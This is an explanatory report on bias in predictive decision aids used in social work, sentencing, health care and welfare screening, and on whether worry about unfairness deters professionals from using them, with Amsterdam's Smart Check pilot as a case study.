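An invented case shows how the risk of unfairness becomes a personal risk for a social worker. Predictive scores are not yet widely used in English social work, but suppose a council introduces software that scores every report about a child from 1 to 20. A teacher reports that a seven-year-old boy often comes to school hungry and in dirty clothes. His mother lives on benefits and has used public mental health services. The software gives a score of 18, and a social worker has to decide whether to investigate.

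She cannot tell whether the score of 18 reflects danger to the boy or the number of public records about his mother. Screeners in Allegheny County had the same doubt about the score they used.

Suppose the score overstates the risk for poor families, so that among families who score 18, a child is in danger in 30% of the poor ones and 45% of the better-off ones. If the social worker investigates and finds the boy safe, she learns almost nothing about bias, because she would get the same result with 70% of poor families and 55% of better-off ones.

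To detect the bias, a social worker would have to compare many families. She would need about 160 of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a gap between 30% and 45% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If she saw one of each every week, this would take more than three years. She would also need to know what happened in the families that nobody investigated. The council could make the comparison much sooner because it holds the records of all its social workers' cases.

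Meanwhile, she has to decide about this boy, and her profession's rules apply whatever she decides. The standards Rothera and Macdonald list forbid social workers to discriminate or condone discrimination. They also require social workers to recognise possible bias in decisions and to record how they reach their own.

If she investigates because of the score, she may be treating a poor family more harshly than a better-off family in the same situation. But if she disregards the score because she suspects bias, she has to write down a suspicion that nothing in this case can prove.

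Either decision can also turn out badly. If she closes the report and the boy is later hurt, anyone who reviews the file will see that the software gave an 18 and that she overrode it. If she investigates and finds nothing wrong, the mother, who may already distrust social workers, may conclude that the council is punishing her for being poor and for having asked for help. If the mother then stops using mental health services, or tells the next social worker as little as possible, the boy could end up less safe.

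The mother might also complain of discrimination, and the social worker would be unable to show that the score had treated the family fairly. Investigating is probably still safer for the social worker's career, because a serious injury attracts far more attention than an unnecessary visit, whose burden falls mostly on the family.

She can reduce the problem by starting with the facts. She could ask the teacher how long this has been going on and whether the boy seems afraid to go home, and ask the mother whether she can afford food and has a working washing machine. If money is the problem, practical help may do more good than an investigation. But the 18 stays in the file, and she still has to explain why she did not act on it.

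### Responsibility without control

Professionals often have to answer for tools they did not choose. Of the 1,093 American social workers who told Borah and colleagues about their role in workplace decisions about AI, 42.1% said they had none. Haider and colleagues report that it is legally unclear who is responsible for decisions made by AI systems in social work.

Professionals can also find it difficult to disagree with software. One English employer told Rothera and Macdonald that computer-led thinking would be hard to contradict and might lead some social workers to rely on data instead of their professional judgment. A systems developer feared that, in a dispute, people would trust an inaccurate AI transcript over the social worker's memory of the meeting.

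Judges have more authority than social workers, and in Virginia they responded very differently to the same recommendation. In the 2016 financial year, according to Garrett and Monahan, judges gave alternative sentences to anywhere from 7% to 85% of their low-risk offenders. Differences between cases and in the local supply of treatment explain part of this range, but it is so wide that a judge cannot plausibly attribute a sentence to the tool.

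Judges also face blame from the public. Garrett and Monahan quote the law professor Colin Starger on Maryland, where more defendants stayed in jail without bail after the state restricted money bail. Starger said judges are politically accountable and fear releasing someone who then commits a crime. A judge with that fear has a reason to follow a high score even if she doubts it. The same fear can lead her to reject a recommendation of leniency, as happened in Kentucky.

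The Tübingen clinicians' proposal to make manufacturers responsible has some logic, because a manufacturer can test its product on thousands of patients, which a doctor cannot do. But hospitals choose which patients to use the software on and where to set the cut-off, and doctors decide when to override the result. Any of these choices can create a disparity even if the product is sound, so hospitals and doctors would have to keep part of the responsibility.

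### What the law requires

American and European law places many of the duties on institutions, which are better able to test a tool than a single doctor or social worker.

In American health care, the main rule is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the federal health department issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything that supports a clinical decision, from machine-learning software to a paper flowchart, including formulas like the old kidney test.

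The rule also creates two continuing duties, which took effect on 1 May 2025. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure a protected trait. For each of these tools, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Whether its efforts are reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, and on what the developer has told it about the tool.

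These duties have gaps. The duty to search does not cover a score that uses proxy variables such as neighbourhood or past costs but none of the protected traits, though the general ban on discrimination still applies. Poverty is not a protected trait, so bias against poor patients is covered only if it is also discrimination on one of the listed grounds.

The duties fall on the organisation that receives the federal money. A doctor employed by a hospital is not usually responsible for auditing its software, but a doctor who owns a practice that takes Medicare or Medicaid patients may be.

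For judges, the best-known American ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to prison had mentioned his high COMPAS scores. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, recounts Loomis's objection that he could not review the basis for the proprietary assessment. The court rejected his appeal, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

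Under the Wisconsin court's ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report that contains the score must also include written warnings, including that the scores are based on group data and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

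The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. It also leaves a judge in much the same position as the invented social worker. The judge knows the score may be biased, but she can't tell from the warning how biased it is or whether the bias affects the defendant in front of her.

The European Union's AI Act goes further in regulating what institutions owe the people who use these tools. It classes many systems as high-risk, including some that assess the risk of reoffending, assist judges or help decide who can receive public benefits. Developers must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much and disregard its output. The organisation using it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Public bodies must also assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights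 before first using many of these systems.

Under these rules, a probation officer could expect her employer to train her and let her depart from a score. The employer would still have to check separately for differences between groups.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as those in courts and public benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which included many medical devices under the original Act, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

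Other laws against discrimination still apply during the delay. Dutch inspectors concluded that OXREC's use of neighbourhood and income was prohibited, and they did not need the AI Act's high-risk rules to do so.

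## Does worry about unfairness keep professionals from using the tools?

Worry about bias can make people less willing to recommend a decision aid, but it rarely seems to be the main reason professionals don't use one. In surveys, clinicians' plans to use a tool depend partly on whether they expect it to help. In practice, lawyers, judges and caseworkers have ignored tools mostly because they did not know where to look for them, found them unhelpful or thought the tools lacked important facts. Worry about bias may matter more when an institution decides whether to offer a tool or what it should show.

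The surveys and field studies cover real professionals, but researchers never changed how worried people were about bias. The experiments that varied an algorithm's fairness, or what people read about it, used artificial decisions, and no participant acted as a doctor, judge or social worker.

### What clinicians plan to do

*Investigating Clinicians' Intentions and Influencing Factors* (2025) reports a survey of 247 clinicians at three large Shanghai hospitals, conducted between December 2023 and March 2024, about software that suggests diagnoses. Clinicians who saw more risk in the software were much less willing to use it (standardised coefficient −0.579). On the survey's five-point scales, the model's estimate is that a clinician who rated the risk 0.85 points higher than a colleague, a difference of one standard deviation, would rate their intention to use the software about 0.74 points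 lower if their other answers were the same. The expectation that the software would improve their work had a smaller coefficient, 0.228.

The survey measured perceived risk as a whole, so its results don't show how much of it was worry about bias. Most clinicians saw little risk of any kind, and their average rating was 1.80 out of 5. When the researchers asked 48 of them what the software lacked, the most common theme was security risks, which the researchers link to a lack of explanations. Others wanted more personal interaction or a better fit with their daily work.

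Other surveys also fail to separate worry about unfairness from other concerns. In *Beyond willingness*, a study of pharmacists, perceived risk reduced willingness to use AI, but the measure of risk combined fairness with privacy and legal liability. Perceived risk was also the strongest negative influence on intention to use AI in *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, where the main concerns were privacy, safety, liability and errors. The Saudi health workers reported high trust in AI even though they also rated its risks highly.

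In *Balancing Value and Risk*, Curiello, Chapman and Wyatt (2026) surveyed 215 clinicians, nearly all of them Italian, about seven possible concerns, measuring bias separately from the others. Curiello's doctoral thesis gives the detailed results. The second column of figures in the table shows how strongly each concern predicted perceived risk after accounting for the other six. The last column shows each concern's simple correlation with the intention to use AI, on a scale from −1 to 1.

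| Concern | Average, from 1 to 7 | Effect on perceived risk | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | 4.42 | 0.28 | −0.30 |
| Communication barriers | 4.63 | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| Legal liability | 4.99 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Social bias | 4.17 | Not significant | −0.20 |
| Privacy | 4.36 | Not significant | −0.19 |
| Lack of standards | 5.05 | Not significant | −0.05 |
| Mistrust of AI | 4.33 | −0.14 | 0.42 |

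Bias worried these clinicians least, and worry about it did not significantly predict how risky they thought the software was. *Use of AI-based tools for healthcare purposes* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2020) surveyed consumers with an earlier version of the same risk questions. According to Curiello, worry about bias did not predict perceived risk in that survey either.

Bias may still matter. Clinicians who worried about bias also tended to worry about poor performance (correlation 0.57), perhaps because the two worries are partly the same. A doctor might expect a skin-cancer program to perform badly because it is less accurate for her darker-skinned patients. Much of the effect of worry about bias would then appear in the model as an effect of worry about performance.

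The last column avoids this problem, although it has others. Worry about bias correlated more strongly with intention than worry about liability did, but the correlation was still weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is about 4% for worry about bias and intention, and about 47% for perceived benefits and intention, which had a correlation of 0.69.

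Even the concerns that raised perceived risk had little effect on intention to use the tools. Perceived risk had a coefficient of −0.18 for intention, and concern about poor performance had a coefficient of 0.28 for perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives an effect on intention of about −0.05 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in practice.

Oddly, clinicians who scored higher on mistrust of AI were also keener to use it. Curiello and colleagues suggest that mistrust may reflect healthy professional scepticism. A simpler possibility is that a high score on the mistrust questions meant more trust.

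*Algorithm aversion to mobile clinical decision support among clinicians* (Bankuoru Egala and Liang, 2024) used a different method, conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between versions of a product and researchers infer which features matter to them. The 362 clinicians disliked apps that undermined their authority and gave inconsistent results, and they resisted apps that would not let them change a result. The summary of the findings does not mention bias. Although the apps were hypothetical, these choices are more informative than ratings, because a person can rate every risk as serious but has to give something up when choosing.

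### Why the surveys cannot show cause

A clinician who dislikes AI for some other reason, such as fear of losing her job, may agree with every criticism of it on a questionnaire. Worry about bias would then be correlated with low intention to use the tools without causing it. Experience could also affect worry, since a doctor who uses a tool every day may become comfortable with it or discover its flaws.

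The opposite error is also possible. Training in AI might make people both more likely to use it and more aware of its biases, which would hide a real deterrent effect of concern about bias. In this invented example, 100 professionals have had training and 100 have not.

| | Worried about bias | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48 of 80 use the tool (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Untrained | 4 of 20 (20%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
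| Everyone | 52 of 100 (52%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

Among both trained and untrained people, use of the tool is 15 percentage points lower for those who worry about unfairness than for those who don't. Yet in the group as a whole, worried people use it more. There is some reason to suspect a similar pattern in social work, where Rothera and Macdonald found that innovators and technical experts raised bias more than other respondents did.

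Professionals also don't always act as they plan to. *Investigating Clinicians’ Intentions and Influencing Factors* mentions a Shanghai hospital where the usage rate of diagnostic software was 43% a year after its introduction, lower than expected. The reasons were distrust and a poor fit with clinicians' routines.

### Telling managers that bias is unavoidable

In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) tested whether hearing about bias puts people off algorithms. They recruited about 500 American adults with management experience and asked whether a company should adopt an algorithm. Each person considered two cases. In one, hiring software recommended 71% men for technical jobs. In the other, lending software charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly higher interest than White borrowers.

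Between the two cases, a random third of the participants read an article arguing that nobody can fully remove bias from AI. Another third read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing.

Reading the first article lowered participants' recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with reading nothing. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of support to about the 39th. Reading the second article raised them by 0.19 standard deviations, but this estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

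Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity may explain part of the difference. People who had read that bias is unavoidable thought these problems were significantly more likely than people who had read the other article. Worry about bias may therefore lead to worry about liability, although surveys list the two as competing concerns.

Cowgill and colleagues conclude that the first article leads managers to abandon AI, but the evidence for outright rejection is weak. When participants had to choose between the algorithm and the existing process, the article had no significant effect. The figures for that choice also look wrong. When the researchers asked everyone to answer again, imagining six months of work on fairness, the published effects of both articles reversed but stayed almost exactly the same size. The same happened in a second experiment. Real changes of mind are unlikely to be so regular,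 so a coding error seems possible.

Everyone in the experiment read about the imbalance in each case, and the experiment tested the effect of adding that such bias is inescapable. It therefore also did not test what happens when people first learn that a tool is biased.

Comparing the algorithm with the existing process had a much larger effect than either article. In both cases, the company's current process produced greater disparities than the algorithm. The researchers told a random third of the participants this, and those participants recommended the algorithm 0.65 standard deviations more strongly than people who heard nothing about the current process. Evidently, many of them did not see the algorithm's own disparities as a decisive reason to reject it.

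In the second experiment, also with about 500 people, participants read an expert's favourable or unfavourable report on the ethics of the particular algorithm. Recommendations were 1.1 standard deviations higher after the favourable report. Every participant read a report, so the experiment cannot show how much the favourable one raised recommendations and how much the unfavourable one lowered them. The gap still suggests that a specific assessment by an expert the company has hired may matter far more than a general article about bias.

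These participants resemble a hospital executive choosing software more than a doctor using it, because they were deciding for an organisation, about thousands of applicants they would never meet, and had no professional code to follow. They also answered immediately after reading, so the effect might fade within days. A judge who already knows a tool might be harder to sway with an article, but she might also react more strongly to the thought of treating the defendant in front of her unfairly.

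### Who cares whether an algorithm uses gender

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, considered the people being judged separately from those judging them. In an online experiment, some participants acted as workers and completed a set of tasks. They could choose whether an algorithm or another participant, acting as a manager, decided whether to hire them or a competitor. Workers chose the algorithm more often when they knew it did not use gender to predict their performance.

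The managers could make hiring decisions themselves or delegate them to the algorithm. They became more willing to delegate after getting feedback on how well they had picked the best workers, because on average they had overestimated their own ability. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make managers or workers more willing to use it.

The experiment therefore shows that fairness matters to people judged by an algorithm, but it does not show that concern about fairness deters professionals from using one. The documented obstacle for the managers was overconfidence. Many of the Pennsylvania judges described below also thought their own sentencing was better than their colleagues'.

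### Public defenders who left a tool unused

Public defenders are lawyers who represent people too poor to hire their own. They often advise clients on whether to accept a plea deal, so it would help them to know what sentence a judge is likely to impose. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicts this. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in a test the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did.

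They used the software so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences, which had been the point of the experiment. This suggests that surveys measuring only whether people intend to use a tool may not predict whether they will use it.

Abrams and colleagues identified several reasons from interviews and the test. The defenders had established routines and doubted that a new tool would be worth the trouble of changing them. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked facts they had about a case, even though it was more accurate than their intuition. The design of the software also raised difficult ethical questions, which could reduce trust and use.

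A defence lawyer who cares about fairness could reasonably distrust a model that predicts sentences, whether or not it includes race. Suppose local judges give Black defendants longer sentences than White defendants for the same offence. A model that includes race will predict those sentences more accurately, but a lawyer who relies on it may advise a Black client to accept a harsher deal. If the model leaves race out, she may advise the client to reject a deal and then see the client get a longer sentence than she expected.

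Worry about unfairness may have contributed to the low use, but the researchers could not measure how much. Routine alone could explain much of the low use, because someone who never opens a program has little reason to form a view about its ethics.

Language models raise other problems for public defenders. For *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) interviewed 17 defenders and found that the risk of hallucinations, in which a model invents facts or legal cases, was one of the common barriers to using AI. There is little other research to compare this with. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) noted that little was publicly known about how public defenders view AI.

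### Judges who ignored a score

Since July 2020, courts in Pennsylvania have had a tool called the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. It adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions to estimate whether a person will be convicted again within three years of release. Judges do not see the result. If the estimated risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on a form to suggest ordering a report about the defendant before sentencing. The tool was meant to help judges find people who could receive an alternative to prison.

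Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties for *Ghosting the Machine*. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it ever affecting the decision to order a report. The state's sentencing commission also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Judges ignored the tool mostly because they did not find it useful. They already had habits about when to order a report, and nearly half said they learned little from one. In several counties, a judge could get the same information by talking to the defendant. Many judges also knew almost nothing about the tool. Several asked Pruss where on the form it appeared, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because she had said the county was using it. The commission's staff said the pandemic had disrupted their information campaign.

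Many judges were concerned about bias, but they usually raised it as a secondary concern, when Pruss asked what else worried them. About half objected that a formula ignores the defendant's humanity, a more common objection than racial or other bias. Others trusted their own experience more than the tool, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Some judges thought the tool was biased but still better than individual judgment. One who had criticised its racial bias also said courts needed to use it because it was science.

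Interviews with 15 judges cannot show how common each view is across the state. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and they were probably more interested in risk assessment than their colleagues, so the tool may be even less popular than it seems. Pruss says she has supported campaigns against this kind of technology, so she is less likely to have overlooked objections about bias.

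Yet public worry about bias may have reduced use by leading the commission to give judges less information, an effect the judges did not mention. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public statements about the tool, nearly all of them hostile. The Appeal's *The Danger of Automating Criminal Justice* describes a hearing in Philadelphia where all 25 people who testified argued that the tool would perpetuate racial bias. The commission responded by removing the most controversial parts. An earlier version had shown judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's scores, but the final version shows only the two words.

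According to Pruss, these changes are part of why judges found the tool useless. More than half of them wanted other information, and one would have preferred a plain label of high, moderate or low risk. Some supporters of risk assessment liked a more detailed tool already in use in their counties. Worry about bias thus seems to have made the tool less useful, which helped lead judges to ignore it. A survey limited to judges' own reasons would have missed this. However, nobody has tested the original version on the same judges, so it is uncertain how many would have used it.

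Some judges also worried about harm unrelated to differences between groups. A report can take 60 days or longer, and a defendant with a minor charge might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone in jail for eight more weeks because of a computer program. A researcher using a questionnaire with a box marked "unfair to defendants" could easily count that answer as worry about bias.

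### What caseworkers objected to

Eiermann and colleagues recorded caseworkers in Colorado. The caseworkers opened their risk scores, but the scores changed only two decisions. The transcripts show why the caseworkers dismissed the other scores. These reasons are more reliable than answers to an interviewer because the caseworkers gave them while discussing real families.

Caseworkers had three main complaints about the score: it gave too much weight to the past, exaggerated particular factors such as alcohol, and ignored the circumstances. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the office had already investigated the problems behind it. In several other cases, the family was already in contact with a social worker or a counsellor. Some objections were mistaken. Caseworkers often assumed the score included the parents' criminal records, but it did not.

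The first complaint is close to a worry about bias, and many of the Allegheny County screeners made a similar one about families with long public records. But the Colorado caseworkers used the argument to explain why a particular score was wrong. They did not conclude that the tool was unfair to a group of people, and they kept looking at it. If this was worry about unfairness, it affected only how much weight they gave the score.

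The caseworkers also had practical reasons to give the score little weight. They had usually reached a view before they looked it up, and reports that arrived after 5 p.m. had no score. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know what the numbers meant.

The statistical result is less conclusive than the transcripts. The estimated association between the score and the decision to investigate was close to zero, but only some of the 207 reports had a score. The odds of an investigation for a report that scored 15 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds for one that scored 5. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, which could have discouraged them from criticising the tool on principle, though they spoke freely about other matters.

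### Use and worry rising together

Repeated surveys show that worry about bias does not stop a profession from adopting AI. In the American Psychological Association's surveys of US psychologists, the share who had used AI at work rose from 29% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, while the share concerned about bias rose from 54% to 63%. The two 2025 shares add up to 119%, so if they refer to the same respondents, at least 19% had used AI at work and were concerned about bias.

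But worry could still have kept some psychologists from using AI. For example, if 22% of the worried psychologists and 37% of the others used AI in 2024, and 50% and 66% did in 2025, the totals would match the surveys' 29% and 56%. Worried psychologists would still have been about 15 percentage points less likely to use AI in both years. Cheaper software, encouragement from employers and better models could have raised use in both groups.

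The association could answer part of the question by reporting AI use separately for psychologists who worry about bias and those who don't. Following the same people from year to year would be better, because it would show whether those who become worried then use AI less. It might also show that people begin to worry about bias after they start using the tools and see their output.

More than 80% of US physicians used AI in 2026, according to the American Medical Association. In the 2023 survey by Ratnaparkhi and colleagues, 62% of doctors feared that AI would replicate human biases. If that share still held across the profession, at least 42% of doctors would be using AI despite this fear. The surveys had different samples, so this is only a rough estimate.

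High totals are also weak evidence about the use of risk scores and diagnostic aids, because they count any use of AI at work. A psychologist may be happy for AI to draft a letter to an insurer but never let it judge a patient's symptoms. Few of the social workers Borah and colleagues surveyed used AI to predict risk. Worry about bias could be keeping that number low while use for paperwork grows quickly, or most social workers may have no tool for predicting risk. Professionals who avoid risk scores may still be exposed to bias, because summaries can also be biased, as Rickman found.

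### When an institution makes the choice

Professionals can refuse a tool only if they have access to it and are free to ignore it. OXREC, the Dutch probation score, was compulsory, so officers who distrusted it could override it but could not easily avoid it. When the probation service suspended it, all officers stopped using it, whatever they thought of it.

The inspectors had also found serious software errors, so bias was not the only reason for that decision. But the case shows why studies of individual reluctance can miss much of the effect of worry about unfairness, since one manager can remove a tool from hundreds of offices. Managers also worry for different reasons than the people who use the tool. They may face a lawsuit, an official inspection or hostile newspaper articles about thousands of decisions, while a probation officer has to justify one recommendation at a time.

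The managers in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues faced this kind of choice. An institution can also respond to worry about bias by weakening a tool instead of rejecting it, as Pennsylvania's sentencing commission did.

To measure how often worry about unfairness leads hospitals, courts and councils to reject, weaken or withdraw a tool, researchers would need records of those decisions and the reasons for them. Staff surveys cannot provide this, because a social worker has no reason to report refusing a tool that her council decided not to buy.

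## What makes a tool fairer, and does that win professionals over?

Developers and institutions can make a decision aid fairer in several ways, but every remedy leaves some bias in place. Amsterdam applied most of the recommended safeguards to a tool for screening welfare applications, then abandoned it in 2023 because a live trial could not rule out discrimination. Professionals say they prefer fairer tools, though they usually care more about accuracy, and it is uncertain whether making a tool fairer would lead them to use it more.

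### A better target and better data

Changing what a model predicts can remove much of its bias, as it did with the American care-management score. But in some fields, people disagree about what the model should predict instead.

For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed 12 call screeners and supervisors who use Allegheny County's child-protection score. All five who were asked about the score's target thought it predicted a different kind of risk from the one they assess. Several screeners wanted to know whether the child was safe now, rather than whether officials would later remove the child from home. A model of immediate harm would suit their decision better, but the county has no reliable record of harm to children whom nobody visits.

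More representative data help when a model was trained on too few people of a certain kind. *Algorithmic Bias from the Perspectives of Healthcare Professionals*, by Xu and Babaian, mentions a skin-disease model that was trained on data from 17 American services and performed much worse on cases from Colombia. However, collecting new records is slow and expensive, and more records do not help if nobody writes down the relevant fact. One of the health workers Xu and Babaian interviewed described a tool that advises whether patients can go home from hospital but ignores what their homes are like. In Massachusetts, which has many old houses, a patient may have to climb 30 steps to get inside.

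### Why 40 patients are too few

A hospital can test an aid on its own patients before relying on it, but it may have too few patients from a minority group to learn much. Suppose an aid misses 20% of ill patients in the majority group, a figure the hospital knows precisely from thousands of cases. Last year the hospital used the aid on 40 patients from a minority group. Ten of them were ill, and the aid missed two, also 20%.

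The aid looks fair, but its false negative rate is based on only the 10 patients who were ill. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 3% to 56%. If the aid really missed 40% of ill minority patients, the hospital would have a 17% chance of seeing two misses or fewer. If the aid were fair, the hospital would have a 12% chance of seeing at least four misses and suspecting that the rate had doubled.

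The hospital would need about 36 ill minority patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 40% at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 137 to detect a rate of 30%. Since a quarter of its minority patients are ill, it would have to test about 144 minority patients in the first case and 548 in the second. At 40 a year, that would take nearly four years or nearly 14 years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the software by then.

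Fourteen similar hospitals could collect enough cases in one year by pooling their results. This would reveal a fault in the software itself, but it could hide a problem at a single hospital, such as an old scanner. A small local test is still worth doing because it can detect a severe failure. If the aid missed eight of the ten ill patients, chance would be very unlikely to explain it.

Local testing matters to the people who choose tools. A chief medical informatics officer told Xu and Babaian that a model would be more acceptable if it had good results on past data from the hospital's own patients and a plan for repeated checks. The same officer was holding back many tools that give clinical recommendations, so doctors at that hospital could not use them, whatever they thought of them. The officer also said that few people were thinking about how to assess such tools for bias and safety.

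### Separate cut-offs

If a test shows that an aid misses more ill people in one group, the hospital can lower the cut-off for that group without retraining the model. As with the chest X-ray software, this causes more false alarms in that group, and the cut-off may be unreliable if the group is small. With 10 ill patients, for example, a cut-off that catches eight lies between the second- and third-lowest scores, so one unusual patient could move it a long way.

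The law may also forbid separate cut-offs. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races in employment tests. Hospitals and courts follow other rules, but they too may have to defend treating people differently by race.

### Monitoring and the right to contest

Monitoring a tool after launch can reveal problems that old records cannot, such as a change in who applies for help. To do it properly, an office needs to know what happened to people the tool did not flag, because checking only flagged people reveals false alarms but not the cases the tool missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged people takes staff time, and in welfare or child protection it subjects some families to an intrusive inquiry merely to produce statistics.

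A right to contest the result can correct mistakes that no statistical test would find, such as a record that belongs to someone else. But people can only contest decisions they know about. A patient whom a care-management score ranks too low gets no refusal letter to appeal against. People who are ill, frightened or short of money may also be less likely to appeal. An office can check for these differences by recording who appeals and who wins.

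### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful with algorithms. The Dutch government had used one to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Most were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer welfare applicants and choose them more fairly.

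Caseworkers were reading every application and sending doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. Its developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, and chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect.

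A flag alone could not lead to a refusal. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a human review in which one employee checked the flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision. The city planned training to keep staff from trusting the model too much, and it assessed the likely effects on privacy and human rights. The consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

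The city also consulted its Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates. Because of the council's objections, the developers reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. In March 2022, the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the tool was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

### How the city measured bias

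Officials wanted wrongful flags to affect the same share of applicants in every group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
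| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants about 30% worse by the city's measure (second row). But its flags were correct more often for non-Dutch applicants, so the model was biased against Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row. The city chose its measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

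### Reweighting and the live pilot

The developers used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others, to correct the bias by nationality. Suppose the records contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators judged that 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants deserved investigation. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups come to about 50. The developers also weight the remaining cases so that they come to 50 in each group. The model is then less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. This corrects the records if investigators had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, but distorts them if the difference was real.

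On the old applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could also hide bias against a narrower group, such as migrant women.

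In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes a final evaluation in which the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. According to that evaluation, the city could not determine whether the model discriminated.

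If the model did flag too many people, its training data are a likely reason. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the cut-off was probably too low. Raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, the figure would be about 3%.

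Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

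Monitoring let the city find the problem within months, before the model had screened many people, but the earlier safeguards had not prevented it. The model's good results on old applications did not predict how it would treat new ones.

### What developers have to disclose

Disclosure can mislead when it isn't kept up to date. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, and the entry was last changed in September 2025. But the entry still includes a claim, made before the pilot's results, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

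In American health care, the main disclosure rule is HTI-1, which the federal health department finalised in December 2023. It covers developers of certified health-record software, which most hospitals use because some federal payments depend on it. Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool as part of this software have had to give users 31 kinds of information about the tool, including its purpose, the uses to avoid, the data used to develop it, how the developer checked it for fairness and how well it performed.

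The rule helps a hospital ask better questions, but it does not require a tool to be fair. A developer can state that it has no results from outside data. The duty also does not cover every tool a hospital buys from another company or builds itself.

The informatics officer whom Xu and Babaian interviewed expected such rules to make developers much more open. But in December 2025 the office that runs the certification programme proposed removing the requirement for this information, as part of a wider deregulation known as HTI-5. Hospitals would then have to negotiate with suppliers for it themselves.

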